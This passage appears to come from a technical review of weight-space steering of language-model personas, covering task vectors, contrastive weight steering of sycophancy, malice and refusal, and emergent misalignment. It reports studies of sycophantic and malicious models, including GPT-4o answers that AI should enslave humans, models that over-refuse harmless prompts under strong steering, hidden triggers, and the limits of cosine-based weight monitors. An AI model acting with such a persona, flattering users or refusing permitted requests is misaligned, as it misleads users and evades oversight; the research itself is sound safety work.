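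Adding each vector to the original model at twenty scales from 0.1 to 2.0 raised or lowered the score for the steered trait in a nearly straight line, with correlations above 0.9. Agreeableness scores on Llama ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for a method that adjusts individual neurons. The trait kept getting stronger at scales above 1, which take the model further than its training did. The model with low agreeableness wrote "I'm only interested in people who can help me achieve my goal" at a scale of 1 and "you're just a pawn in my game" at a scale of 2.

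The vectors clearly work when added. Subtracting them gives stranger results, shown here for Llama next to the results of adding them at a scale of 1:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High vector added | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Low vector added | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
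| High vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Subtracting the low-openness vector lowers the model's openness score from 4.24 to 3.44. If the vector contained only low openness, subtracting it should raise the score. For all five factors, subtracting either the high-trait or the low-trait vector leaves the score below the original. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector increased the score, but their table shows an increase only relative to subtracting the high-trait vector.

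### What the original model doesn't cancel

We can see why by splitting each pair of vectors into a shared part s and an opposed part t:

τ_high = s + t and τ_low = s − t

Here s is half the sum of the two vectors and t is half their difference. The shared part, s, contains whatever both training runs taught, including the subjects of the dialogues, the usual length and layout of an answer, and the tendency to talk like a person with a personality. Subtracting the original model's weights leaves s in the vector, but the contrastive direction τ_high − τ_low = 2t does not contain it.

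The shared part, s, appears to be large. For openness, the scores after the two subtractions average 2.86, which is 1.38 below the original model's score. Half the gap between the two scores is 0.58. If the effects add up, the shared part moved the score more than twice as far as the trait did. The shared effect is larger than the trait effect for every factor, though the two are nearly equal for extraversion.

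Sun and colleagues found cosines above 0.3 between their ten vectors, including those for the high and low ends of the same trait. For two vectors of equal length with cosine c, the shared part makes up (1 + c)/2 of each vector's squared length. That is 65% at a cosine of 0.3, but 8% for the Outgoing and Solitary activation vectors, which had a cosine of −0.843. Those activation vectors were contrastive directions, so the shared part had already been subtracted out.

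The models' answers hint at what s does. After a subtraction, the models began to say things like "As an AI, I do not have feelings", even though the system prompt had told them to imagine being a real person. An answer like that will probably score low on openness, extraversion and neuroticism. Sun and colleagues similarly conclude that their vectors include conversational structure and emotional expression as well as the trait. They had the two parts needed to build a contrastive vector for every trait, but they don't report testing one.

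They also don't report answer length or subject matter. Using a single dataset for all ten traits may make the vectors more comparable, but it doesn't remove the dataset's own patterns from any of them. The results of each single-trait test cover only the trait being steered, so we don't know whether the extraversion vector changed neuroticism.

The shared part may also explain why instruction-following fell when the researchers combined traits. They merged five vectors, one per factor, in all 32 combinations of high and low, and the drop appeared once the five scales added up to more than 2.0. Five vectors at 0.5 each add the shared part at a total strength of 2.5, more than in any single-vector test. My guess is that this caused the drop, but nobody has tested it by adding the shared part alone.

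To avoid the damage, Sun and colleagues kept each scale between 0.1 and 0.4. Within that range, the correlation between scale and questionnaire score averaged 0.575, well below the single-vector figure of over 0.9. Some of the drop must come from the narrow range, since the effects of small changes in scale are harder to distinguish from noise. A plain prompt with five adjectives per trait did better, at 0.834. For word use, prompting and the best merging method were about equal on Llama, at 0.289 and 0.304, but prompting did better on Qwen.

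The best method used DaRE, which sets a random half of each vector's entries to zero and doubles the rest. It raised the questionnaire correlation to 0.646. Sun and colleagues credit this to less interference between overlapping vectors. But the reduced overlap is partly an artefact, because random deletion roughly halves the cosine between two vectors. It leaves their expected dot product unchanged but doubles their expected squared lengths. The expected change to the model's weights stays the same, so two trait vectors can look far more independent without their effects being any more separate.

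### Moving a trait to another fine-tuned model

A task vector can be added to any model that started from the same weights. Sun and colleagues added personality vectors to models that had already been trained further for other purposes, including playing characters from a role-playing dataset, chatting in Korean or Chinese, and answering questions about images. A vector made from Llama can't be added to Qwen because the two models' weights don't correspond.

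The formula for the characters was

θ = θ₀ + 0.6·τ_character + 1.4·τ_trait

and the recipe for the Korean model used the same two scales. So the recipients weren't left intact: the merge kept only 60% of the weight change that had made the model Beethoven or taught it Korean. The trait vector went in at well above full strength. This is still a transfer of personality, but it is a weaker test of whether personality leaves the other training alone.

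The trait did transfer, with Beethoven's extraversion score rising from 2.4 to 3.9. Asked whether he is outgoing, the original character says that he would rather compose than attend social gatherings and has few close friends. The merged character calls himself "a social butterfly, always eager to meet new people." Any extraverted Beethoven would have to change some of these claims, because the question is about his personality. Hermione's answer is more concerning because it also loses details of her story. Asked whether she worries a lot, the original character mentions Ron, Harry and the mission to defeat Voldemort. With low neuroticism added, she says that she likes to be prepared and mentions none of them. The low-neuroticism vector may have removed these details, or they may have been lost because the character vector was weaker. Running the character vector at 0.6 with no trait added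 would distinguish between these explanations.

For the Korean and Chinese models, 18 of 20 scores moved in the intended direction, though a few of the 18 changes were tiny. The exceptions were high conscientiousness in Korean, which fell from 4.00 to 3.38, and low neuroticism in Chinese, which rose from 1.43 to 2.00. The vectors came from English dialogues, so their effect on these models means they can't consist only of English vocabulary. This is some of the paper's better evidence that a trait vector contains something general.

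The researchers gave the image model photographs that people with known Big Five scores had liked and asked, "How does this scene make you feel?" Ten annotators judged which of two models responded more favourably. They tended to pick the model whose trait matched that of the people who had liked the photograph. For example, an extraverted model responded more warmly to pictures that extraverts had liked. The vector changed the evaluation as well as the wording, as one would expect of a persona.

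The evidence on capability is more limited. A single vector made no notable difference to scores on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, at any scale up to 2.0. The Korean model scored slightly lower on a translated version, as did the image model on MMBench, a test of image understanding. Neither drop grew much with the scale, which would fit a fixed drop from weakening the effects of the recipient model's own training.

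Sun and colleagues also claim that the vectors don't disrupt general reasoning. They compared the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on GSM8K maths problems and found no significant difference. This suggests that maths problems don't activate the persona very strongly. But the paper doesn't report how many problems the models solved, and a model could process a question in the usual way and still make a mistake in its working.

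### A style minus its opposite

Wang and colleagues' method removes much of the shared part. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 7,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset in two opposite styles. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each set of answers, then subtracted one copy's weights from the other's.

Both copies learned from the same instructions and the same writer, so subject matter and basic layout should largely cancel in the subtraction. For four of the five pairs of styles, GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer and then rewrote it in the opposite style, with instructions to keep all the content and the same number of words. The fifth pair was concise and verbose, for which neither requirement would make sense.

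The length control mostly worked. Answers from the "easy words" and "hard words" models averaged 81 and 82 tokens. Those from the simple-sentence and complex-sentence models averaged 79 and 90, a larger but still modest gap.

Keeping the content the same in both answers was harder. When the question asks for the three primary colours, the positive training answer calls them building blocks for "a vibrant palette of colors", while the negative one says they "can feel limiting". Both answers give the same facts but express different opinions about them. Wang and colleagues didn't check the pairs for matching content, so differences like this one stay in the vector.

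The next table gives the style and quality of the answers at both ends of each pair. Ministral-8B, a small language model, judged quality by whether an answer properly addressed the instruction, and was prompted to ignore style. Dependency distance is the average distance between grammatically linked words, and higher values mean more complex sentence structure.

| Style pair | Style measure | Model's style score | Quality of training answers | Quality of model's answers |
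|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise to verbose | Tokens | 39 to 203 | 0.95 to 0.93 | 0.95 to 0.93 |
| Easy to hard words | Syllables per word | 1.38 to 1.89 | 0.92 to 0.88 | 0.93 to 0.89 |
| Simple to complex sentences | Dependency distance | 1.97 to 3.88 | 0.89 to 0.85 | 0.91 to 0.88 |
| Positive to negative | Sentiment, 0 to 4 | 1.43 to 2.69 | 0.93 to 0.80 | 0.94 to 0.81 |
| Polite to rude | Rudeness, 0 to 3 | 1.85 to 2.07 | 0.95 to 0.68 | 0.95 to 0.73 |

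The loss in the last column comes either from what rude answers leave out or from a judge that penalizes rudeness even when told to ignore it, not from damage to the model. GPT-4o-mini's rude training answers scored even lower than the fine-tuned model's answers, and GPT-4o-mini's weights were unaltered. Few steering papers score their training answers, though doing so is an easy way to distinguish damage to the model from the effect of the style itself.

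Between the two fine-tuned models, style changed almost linearly with the scale, and beyond them it kept changing without a sudden collapse in quality. Asked for two adjectives to describe a teacher, the model averaged 1.12 syllables per word with the scale set below the easy end and 2.31 with it set above the hard end, compared with 1.60 and 1.94 for the two fine-tuned models. The simplest answer described a good teacher as "smart and caring", while the most elaborate one offered "erudition and pedagogical efficacy", which leaves out caring. This is one example, and sampling could account for the difference, but the quality score wouldn't detect it because both answers are proper replies to the question.

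Changing one style also changed others. The rude model used shorter words than the polite one, 1.30 syllables against 1.55, and its sentiment score was 2.54 against 1.89. That sentiment gap is about half the gap between the positive and negative models. Almost the same differences appear in the training answers, so subtracting weights could not have removed them. Wang and colleagues chose the six least entangled pairs of styles for their main demonstration of combining two vectors, and they say they weren't trying to prove that styles are independent. Length and vocabulary difficulty, however, had almost no effect on each other.

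One of their comparison methods runs both fine-tuned models and averages the activations at every layer, instead of merging the weights. This is one of the few direct tests of weights against activations. Merging weights and averaging activations controlled style about equally well, with average errors of 0.73 and 0.67, compared with 2.20 for mixing only the final word probabilities. Merging takes much less computation, since only one model has to run. Prompting did far worse than either for most styles, but the length prompt printed in the appendix asks for complex sentences and never mentions length. If the researchers used that prompt, their result is weak evidence about how well prompting controls length.

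### Taking a chat style into maths and code

For a stronger test, Wang and colleagues added the same vectors to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the chat version of the model, and had it solve problems unlike anything in the style training. They had removed maths and programming from the Alpaca instructions, so a change in how the model writes up a maths problem can't come from having seen maths in that style.

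The maths problems came from GSM8K. The code problems came from a set called Vezora, where an answer passes if the code runs without an error. The first two columns of numbers show how far each style moved when the scale rose by 1. The accuracies and pass rates are approximate because the paper gives them only as charts. The maths range covers the two averaging methods as well as merged weights.

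| Style | Change in chat | Change in maths | GSM8K accuracy | Code pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | 199 | 61 | 0.76 to 0.86 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Word difficulty (syllables per word) | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Sentence complexity (dependency distance) | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.82 to 0.86 | 0.95 to 0.97 |

The styles transfer to maths, but more weakly. The length vector keeps less than a third of its effect, and the other two keep a little over half. Wang and colleagues point out that a worked solution leaves less room for style than a conversation does. The capability test is therefore milder than the scale suggests, because a vector that barely changes the writing is less likely to disrupt the arithmetic.

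Accuracy is mostly preserved, but it changes by four to ten percentage points. That is more than chance would usually produce on 1,319 problems, where the standard error of a score is about one point. Some of the change may come from the other two methods, and adding any vector of that size may also cause some of it. A good control would take the difference between two models trained on the same style with different random seeds and add it at the same length, but the paper doesn't include one.

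The code results look steadier, but they measure only whether a program runs, and a program can run and still return the wrong answer. MBPP is stricter because it checks solutions to Python problems against test cases. In the MBPP experiment, the researchers trained separate concise and verbose models on code, and solutions of moderate length passed most often.

Length is the style I would least expect to be separable from capability, because the same change to the weights can make a model both more concise and worse at reasoning. Extra words are mostly unnecessary in a chat about colours, but in a maths problem they include the working, and Wang and colleagues note that solutions which skip steps come out wrong. When they trained concise and verbose models on GSM8K itself, the accuracies in their charts ranged from about 0.65 to 0.85, a wider spread than any chat style produced.

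Vectors made from English answers also worked in Chinese. The length vector changed how much the model wrote, the complexity vector changed its sentence structure, and the quality score stayed between about 0.90 and 0.92. Together with the maths results, this is strong evidence that a style vector isn't just a memory of the texts used to make it. Nobody measured, in either language, whether the content stayed the same.

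### When one scale isn't enough

Both methods assume that increasing a single number strengthens the trait smoothly. Chen and Pan (2026) tested this in *Fusian* on Qwen3-14B, using the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people by four pairs of opposites such as thinking and feeling. They requested exact strengths, such as 70% feeling, and measured how far the model's answers were from them. With their own version of the personality vector, the answers were off by 11.4 percentage points on average. The correlation between requested and measured strength was 0.62 overall and slightly negative for the intuition trait.

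*Fusian* replaces the single scale with a learned mixture. While a LoRA adapter trains on one trait, Chen and Pan save a copy after every update, score each copy on the questionnaire, and keep ten stable copies that express the trait at different strengths. A small network then learns by trial and error how to blend the ten for any requested strength. The average error fell to 6.8 points and the correlation rose to 0.88.

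Simple scaling works poorly because the feeling score did not rise steadily across the saved copies. It was 61% after three updates, 51% after six and about 96% by update 38, but it did not reach 100% until update 119. Blending the two nearest copies in proportion, without the learned network, was off by 10.0 points on this trait, compared with 5.0 for the full method.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward *Fusian*, because Chen and Pan used the same questionnaire to train the mixing network and to score it, while the personality vector was not trained on that questionnaire. They also report no capability scores, so the extra precision may or may not come with reduced capability.

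In their printed example, which resembles the panicking presenter in Lambert's textbook, a user has botched a presentation through nerves and feels like a failure. At 20% feeling, the model tells the user to analyse what went wrong and practise public speaking. At 50%, it suggests taking a break and then reviewing the performance. At 80%, it sends "a big hug" and gives no advice about presentations.

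## Contrastive weight steering of sycophancy, malice and refusal

Wang and colleagues subtracted one style from its opposite, which mostly changes how an answer reads. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, applied the same subtraction to sycophancy, malice and refusal, which lie at least partly in what the model says. Their method, contrastive weight steering, often carried over to unfamiliar questions better than adding a persona vector to the activations, and it changed the model's answers as well as its tone.

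### From two instructions to one direction

Developers can often recognise good behaviour only in simple cases, and have to hope that training on those cases carries over to harder ones. Fierro and Roger's post about the method describes using a narrow set of examples to imitate this problem. As with persona vectors, the model answers simple questions under two opposed system prompts. The researchers then delete the system prompts and fine-tune one LoRA adapter on each set of questions and answers, choosing the amount of training that gives the lowest error on held-out examples. The difference between the two sets of weights is the contrastive direction w.

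Deleting the system prompts matters because the original model can already flatter people when told to. Without the instruction, an adapter can reproduce the flattering answers only by making the model more inclined to flatter.

Like a task vector, the direction can also go into a model that someone has fine-tuned from the original. A developer whose maths model has become sycophantic can therefore subtract the sycophancy direction:

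θ = θ₀ + τ_maths − λw

The main comparison is with persona vectors, which need no fine-tuning, so the two methods don't have equal training budgets.

### Sycophancy in the answer itself

If a user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a sycophantic model compliments the user and agrees. Steering that affects only tone could remove the compliment but leave the agreement.

Fierro and Roger tested sycophancy on questions that differed more from the training examples than the questions in earlier evaluations of activation steering did. Activation steering was "surprisingly weak" on these questions, and weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of the answer.

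They found much the same in a maths task, where content is easier to check. The model has to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both (12 for 48 and 36). The user also suggests an answer, which is always right during fine-tuning, so the model can do equally well by calculating or by copying the user. In the test, the suggestion is always wrong (6, for example), so copying fails.

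Accuracy normally measures capability, but in this test it should rise as sycophancy falls, because agreeing with the user is always a mistake. A higher score therefore doesn't mean the model has become better at arithmetic. Separating sycophancy from arithmetic ability would require testing the model on problems where the user suggests no answer and on problems where the user is right. A model steered too far might start rejecting correct suggestions.

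Sycophancy may also overlap heavily with other traits. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes steering Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with activation vectors for critical roles, made without examples of sycophancy. On a benchmark based on philosophical questions, selected vectors achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built vector did, though the researchers still used sycophancy examples to set the scale. Vectors for conformist roles had weak and mixed effects instead of increasing sycophancy by a similar amount. Contrastive steering treats a trait and its opposite as two ends of a line, which doesn't seem to fit sycophancy in these models' activations.

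### Malice with and without written reasoning

Fierro and Roger also steered models towards an "evil" persona and gave them multiple-choice questions with ethical and unethical options. When the models answered directly, weight steering carried over to these choices better than activation steering did.

When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the results depended surprisingly heavily on the exact format. Overall, activation steering produced more answers that contradicted the preceding reasoning than weight steering did. For example, a model might argue for returning a lost wallet and then choose to keep it. This may be because a fixed vector, unlike a weight change, can't adjust its effect on the final answer letter to fit what the model has just written.

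This consistency is evidence that a persona changes how a model reasons, as when a malicious model reasons its way to a malicious choice. The reasoning isn't necessarily worse, since a model can work out correctly how to do something harmful. Testing whether it is worse requires problems whose answers don't depend on the model's values.

### Refusal as the scale rises

Fine-tuning a model on maths problems that it always answers can teach it to stop refusing. Fierro and Roger used a narrow set of extremely harmful questions to try to restore refusals in a model trained on GSM8K. They tested the model on GSMDanger, a set of harmful questions phrased like GSM8K problems.

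Weight steering worked where activation steering with the same refusal data did not, and it was also more effective against malice. But the usual remedy, mixing refusal examples into the maths training, generalised "surprisingly far", so a developer who can still change the training data may not need a steering direction.

*C-ΔΘ* includes an independent test of contrastive weight steering on Gemma-3-4B-IT. Each pair in the table gives the percentages of harmless and harmful prompts refused, in that order. The last row is for a separate model fine-tuned only to refuse, with no opposite model subtracted.

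| Model | Crime | Hate | Health | Legal | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 / 34.8 | 0.4 / 64.6 | 0.4 / 4.6 | 0.4 / 1.0 | 0.4 / 8.0 |
| Scale 0.5 | 1.0 / 59.4 | 0.6 / 78.0 | 0.6 / 13.4 | 0.6 / 2.2 | 0.8 / 47.8 |
| Scale 1.0 | 2.2 / 83.6 | 1.0 / 86.4 | 4.2 / 47.2 | 3.2 / 23.8 | 3.6 / 83.0 |
| Scale 1.5 | 7.8 / 96.0 | 1.4 / 92.4 | 40.2 / 89.0 | 34.4 / 81.8 | 32.2 / 99.0 |
| Scale 2.0 | 42.0 / 99.2 | 4.2 / 96.8 | 89.2 / 99.0 | 86.4 / 96.6 | 82.0 / 100.0 |
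| Trained only to refuse | 57.0 / 99.8 | 18.6 / 99.6 | 83.4 / 99.4 | 90.8 / 99.2 | 68.6 / 99.6 |

At a scale of 1.0, the model refuses far more harmful prompts but few harmless ones. At 1.5, it refuses about a third or more of the harmless prompts in three categories. The results come from a single random seed, so the scale at which refusals of harmless prompts jump could differ with another seed.

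The jump makes sense because both adapters learned from harmful prompts, one to refuse them and the other to comply. Their difference therefore contains a tendency to refuse but little information about when to do so. That information has to come from the original model, and strong enough steering overrides it.

Activation steering was much less selective than weight steering on this model. With activation steering, the model refused 90.2% of the harmful crime prompts, but also 68.0% of the harmless ones. With the weight direction, it refused 96.0% of the crime prompts and 7.8% of the harmless ones. This difference supports Fierro and Roger's claim, although the activation method used one general refusal vector for all five categories.

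The benefit of subtracting the opposite model is less clear. At a scale of 1.0, the contrastive model looks far better than the model trained only to refuse, but it also refuses fewer harmful prompts. When both models refuse about 99% of harmful prompts, the contrastive model refuses fewer harmless prompts about crime and sexual content but slightly more about health. A fairer comparison would also scale down the refusal-only weight change.

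A refusal direction also affects prompts outside the topic used to make it. The main method in *C-ΔΘ* restricts the weight change to the parts of the network that matter most for refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a direction trained only on crime prompts raised refusals in a separate set of legal test prompts from 65% to 100%. The parts selected for different categories also overlapped heavily. These results are good evidence that refusal is partly separate from topic, but the spread to other topics is a problem for a developer who wants refusals in only one category.

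### What happened to capability

Fierro and Roger report that weight steering controlled behaviour on unfamiliar questions more strongly than activation steering before general capabilities degraded, though strong enough weight steering still degraded them. They also report that steering a fine-tuned model to reduce sycophancy or restore refusals preserved the gains from its task training but only partly undid the unwanted changes.

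They caution in their post that they checked side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. Such tests can miss damage to long answers and can't show whether a less sycophantic model has become curt or has begun to disagree with users who are right.

For its restricted variant, *C-ΔΘ* gives scores at the strength chosen for each category:

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, original | Llama, edited | Gemma-3-4B-IT, original | Gemma, edited |
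|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.1 | 62.3 to 64.1 | 53.2 | 52.6 to 54.7 |
| GSM8K | 84.4 | 83.2 to 84.3 | 78.2 | 75.7 to 77.1 |
| IFEval | 73.9 | 65.4 to 74.3 | 74.3 | 73.4 to 75.2 |

The largest loss was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer. The Llama model trained to refuse sexual content lost 8.5 points on it and also refused 7.2% of harmless prompts, so some of the loss may come from refusals rather than failed attempts to follow instructions. Maths scores fell slightly in every case. These results are reassuring about the restricted edit, but they are weak evidence about a full contrastive direction, which changes many more weights.

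### When the answer changes along with the tone

The purpose of steering against sycophancy is to change the model's answers, since a model that stops flattering people but still endorses their mistakes remains sycophantic. Weight steering's greater effect on answers is therefore an advantage here rather than an off-target effect.

Changing content as well as tone could be a disadvantage for warmth. If the warm training answers are gentler about users' mistakes, the weight direction may make the model overlook mistakes as well as sound sympathetic. An activation vector that changes only the tone would then be better, even though it would look weaker on Fierro and Roger's tests. Their results show that weight directions can change content, but not that one can choose which content changes.

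Part of the advantage may come from how researchers find the direction rather than from putting it in the weights. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) converts trained weight changes into approximate activation vectors and reports that these control behaviour more accurately than existing activation steering methods. Averaging the activations of two sets of answers is quick, but it may miss directions that training can find.

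One reader of Fierro and Roger's post tried an informal replication, aiming to lower how much a model values authority in moral judgements without changing its score for care. Weight steering lowered authority by 0.89 and care by 0.49, while a mean-difference activation vector lowered them by 1.93 and 1.72. Weight steering therefore had less spillover relative to its effect on authority, but the reader had set its strength by a different rule and expected a larger effect after recalibration. The results also varied widely, and a carefully written prompt had about the same proportion of spillover as weight steering with more than three times the effect.

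### A narrow task can bring a persona with it

The opposite kind of leakage, from task to persona, is known as emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers, including some that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The figure for GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

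The controls suggest that insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause broad misalignment. A model trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent in the examples. Giving someone vulnerable code without telling them implies a different character from supplying it on request.

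In real models, as in the toy model, a weight change can also tie a persona to the topic or format of the training material. Asking for answers as Python code made misalignment more common, and in another experiment the persona appeared only when the user's message contained a trigger.

### Looking for the persona in the weights

Fierro and Roger use their weight directions to look for emergent misalignment without querying the model. They calculate the cosine similarity between τ, the weight change from a fine-tuning run, and an "evil" direction. They made some of the "evil" directions from opposed answers to personality questions and others from task vectors for emergent-misalignment datasets.

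Runs on data known to cause emergent misalignment generally had higher cosines than runs on control data, except in "a few weird cases". The result is most interesting for the direction made from personality questions, because if that direction resembles the change produced by training on insecure code, the two must share something besides a coding task.

Still, the cosine measures the persona's share of the whole weight change, so it can fall even when the persona part stays the same size. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights 1 unit along the evil direction and 10 units along a perpendicular task direction. The cosine with the evil direction is 1/√(10² + 1²), or about 0.10. If the task part doubles, the cosine falls to about 0.05. A threshold of 0.08 would flag the first run and miss the second, although both move the weights equally far along the evil direction. This may or may not explain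 the exceptions, but it is a reason not to rely on one threshold for very different fine-tunes.

Fierro and Roger doubt that a "maybe-unreliable" number is enough to act on. They also point out that the method would miss misalignment that arises from a model's reasoning during a task rather than from a persona encouraged by training. However, it might detect a harmful tendency in the weights before anything triggers it.

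Monitoring activations has produced more precise figures. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven activation directions during LoRA fine-tuning of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across 468 checkpoints from three datasets, their monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous cases and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. On a fourth dataset, harmless fine-tuning also caused large shifts in the activations, but the pattern across the seven directions still distinguished it from dangerous fine-tuning, and a single cosine similarity with an evil vector would not show that pattern.

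Another weight-based method, *Watch the Weights* (2025), finds the main directions in which a fine-tune changed each layer, then checks which inputs activate them, so it doesn't need a direction for evil. It detected a median of 100% of the uses of hidden triggers and 91.0% of the questions about content that a model had been trained to forget. Topics therefore leave traces in weight differences too. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), researchers had never compared weight-based and activation-based methods for finding what a fine-tune changed, so the figures above don't show which is better.

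### Transplanting and inverting a malicious persona

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on what these fine-tunes share. They subtracted the average activations of aligned answers from those of misaligned answers to get a persona direction in Qwen2.5-32B. Adding one model's direction to another model that shared only its pretraining produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, against about 1.1% for random directions. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random one made no real difference.

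The direction is therefore at least partly a cause of the behaviour, but it differs between datasets. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions from insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, after correcting for the general tendency of activations to point in similar directions. The code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the other pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Repeating the code training with different random seeds gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Removing the code direction from the medical model did not remove its misalignment. A single "evil" direction may therefore detect some kinds of malice poorly, which is another possible reason for exceptions in weight monitoring.

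The fine-tuning method also matters. After training on insecure code, models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with rank-32 LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. In a separate comparison of LoRA ranks, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt projected the weight changes onto the persona direction and found that the LoRA change lay along it 3.7 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. They suggest that a small adapter adopts an existing malicious persona because producing insecure code that way takes little capacity, while full fine-tuning has room to learn the coding habit separately. This would fit Fierro and Roger's finding that LoRA worked better than full fine-tuning for monitoring. However, full fine-tuning isn't generally safe, since training on bad medical advice still made about 22% of answers misaligned.

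Two interventions reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code without destroying the coding skill. Presenting the code as a requested security exercise lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.75% to 0.0%. The share of responses that were coherent code rose from 65% to 87%, although the tendency to write insecure code fell from about 28% to 10%. Removing the persona direction from the activations throughout training lowered misalignment among coherent prose answers to 2.0%, compared with 5.1% when the researchers removed a random direction. Insecure code was nearly as common as with the random direction removed, at 8.0% compared with 10.4%. The malicious persona and the narrow skill are separable to a useful degree in this model, but each intervention was tested in only one training run.

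Steering away from the persona during training had the opposite effect for bad medical advice, raising misaligned answers in a 7-billion-parameter model from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. Random directions of the same size left the rate at or below its starting level.

The reversal may happen because the weights learn to compensate for the steering. Suppose training would normally move the activations 3 units towards the persona, and the experimenter subtracts 4 units at every step. The weights then have to supply 7 units to reach the same place, and all 7 remain when the experimenter removes the steering for the test. Drake and Eberstadt give a similar explanation, and note that Chen and colleagues did the opposite, adding a persona vector during training so that the weights needed to shift less towards the trait.

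Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing a persona direction works for covert training data such as insecure code but can backfire for openly harmful data such as bad medical advice. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this. In the code experiment they deleted everything along the direction, so training couldn't compensate by changing the weights to produce more of it. In the medical experiment they subtracted a fixed amount, which training could add back. The two experiments also used different model sizes and kinds of fine-tuning. Deleting the direction during the medical training would show whether the data or the intervention caused the reversal.

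## Ten Big Five adapters tested on six models

Most weight-space experiments on persona so far lack a control adapter, so it is hard to say how much of a change comes from the trait and how much from fine-tuning itself. *Persona Cartography* (Baines, Koroliuk and colleagues, 2026) includes a control adapter alongside ten LoRA adapters, one to raise and one to lower each Big Five trait. The experiments cover six models from three families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The trait adapters change the intended traits and, at moderate scales, lower capability benchmark scores only slightly. But changing one trait also changes others, and the control adapter alone changes the model's behaviour.

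### Training on a description of the trait

The procedure adapts Open Character Training, an existing recipe for giving a model a stable character. It starts from a constitution, a written description of that character. Each of the ten constitutions describes the model as high or low in one trait and as not varying on the other four. According to *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, a page on the wiki of a later project, each full version contains 12 first-person statements, two for each of the trait's six facets, such as fantasy for openness.

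Some facets overlap with capability. The low-conscientiousness constitution includes low self-efficacy, which it describes as "unprepared, ineffective, self-doubting". If the low-conscientiousness adapter lowered a benchmark score, part of the drop would be an expression of the trait.

In the first stage of training, a separate teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, writes two answers to each prompt, one to prefer and one to reject. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the adapter to favour the first. Its basic loss for one pair is

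−log σ( β [ log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)) ] )

Here y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, p is the adapted model's probability for an answer, p₀ is the original model's, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the adapter makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If both answers use bullet points, making bullet points more likely in general barely lowers the loss. DPO therefore includes a subtraction in training, whereas a contrastive direction is computed by subtracting afterwards.

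In the original recipe, the teacher wrote the preferred answer and the model in training wrote the rejected one. The answers therefore differed in which model wrote them as well as in the character they expressed, so an adapter for Llama would partly learn to write like GLM. Baines and colleagues had the teacher write both. They report that this gave a cleaner direction, reduced the correlations between traits, and helped the raising and lowering adapters push in opposite directions. When they replaced GLM with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher, the adapters had essentially the same effects on a personality questionnaire and on MMLU, the only two tests they ran with that teacher. This is some evidence that the adapters don't mostly contain one teacher's habits.

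The second stage fine-tunes the model on texts in which it reflects on itself and talks to itself in character. The aim is for the model to identify as, say, highly agreeable, as well as act that way. But this trains every adapter on a lot of self-description, whatever its trait, and nothing in this stage subtracts out the effect of that shared training.

### Which tests covered which models

Only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went through nearly all the tests. The other five were Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion.

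| Test | What it measures | Models |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIT | Big Five traits, from multiple-choice answers | All six |
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | All six |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | Llama only |
| TruthfulQA | Whether the model repeats common misconceptions | Llama only |
| LLM judge | Traits and coherence in free-form answers | Llama only |
| Apologies, harmful requests, refusals | Rates of each behaviour | Llama only |
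| Frustration | Judge's score over a long conversation | Gemma 3 27B only |

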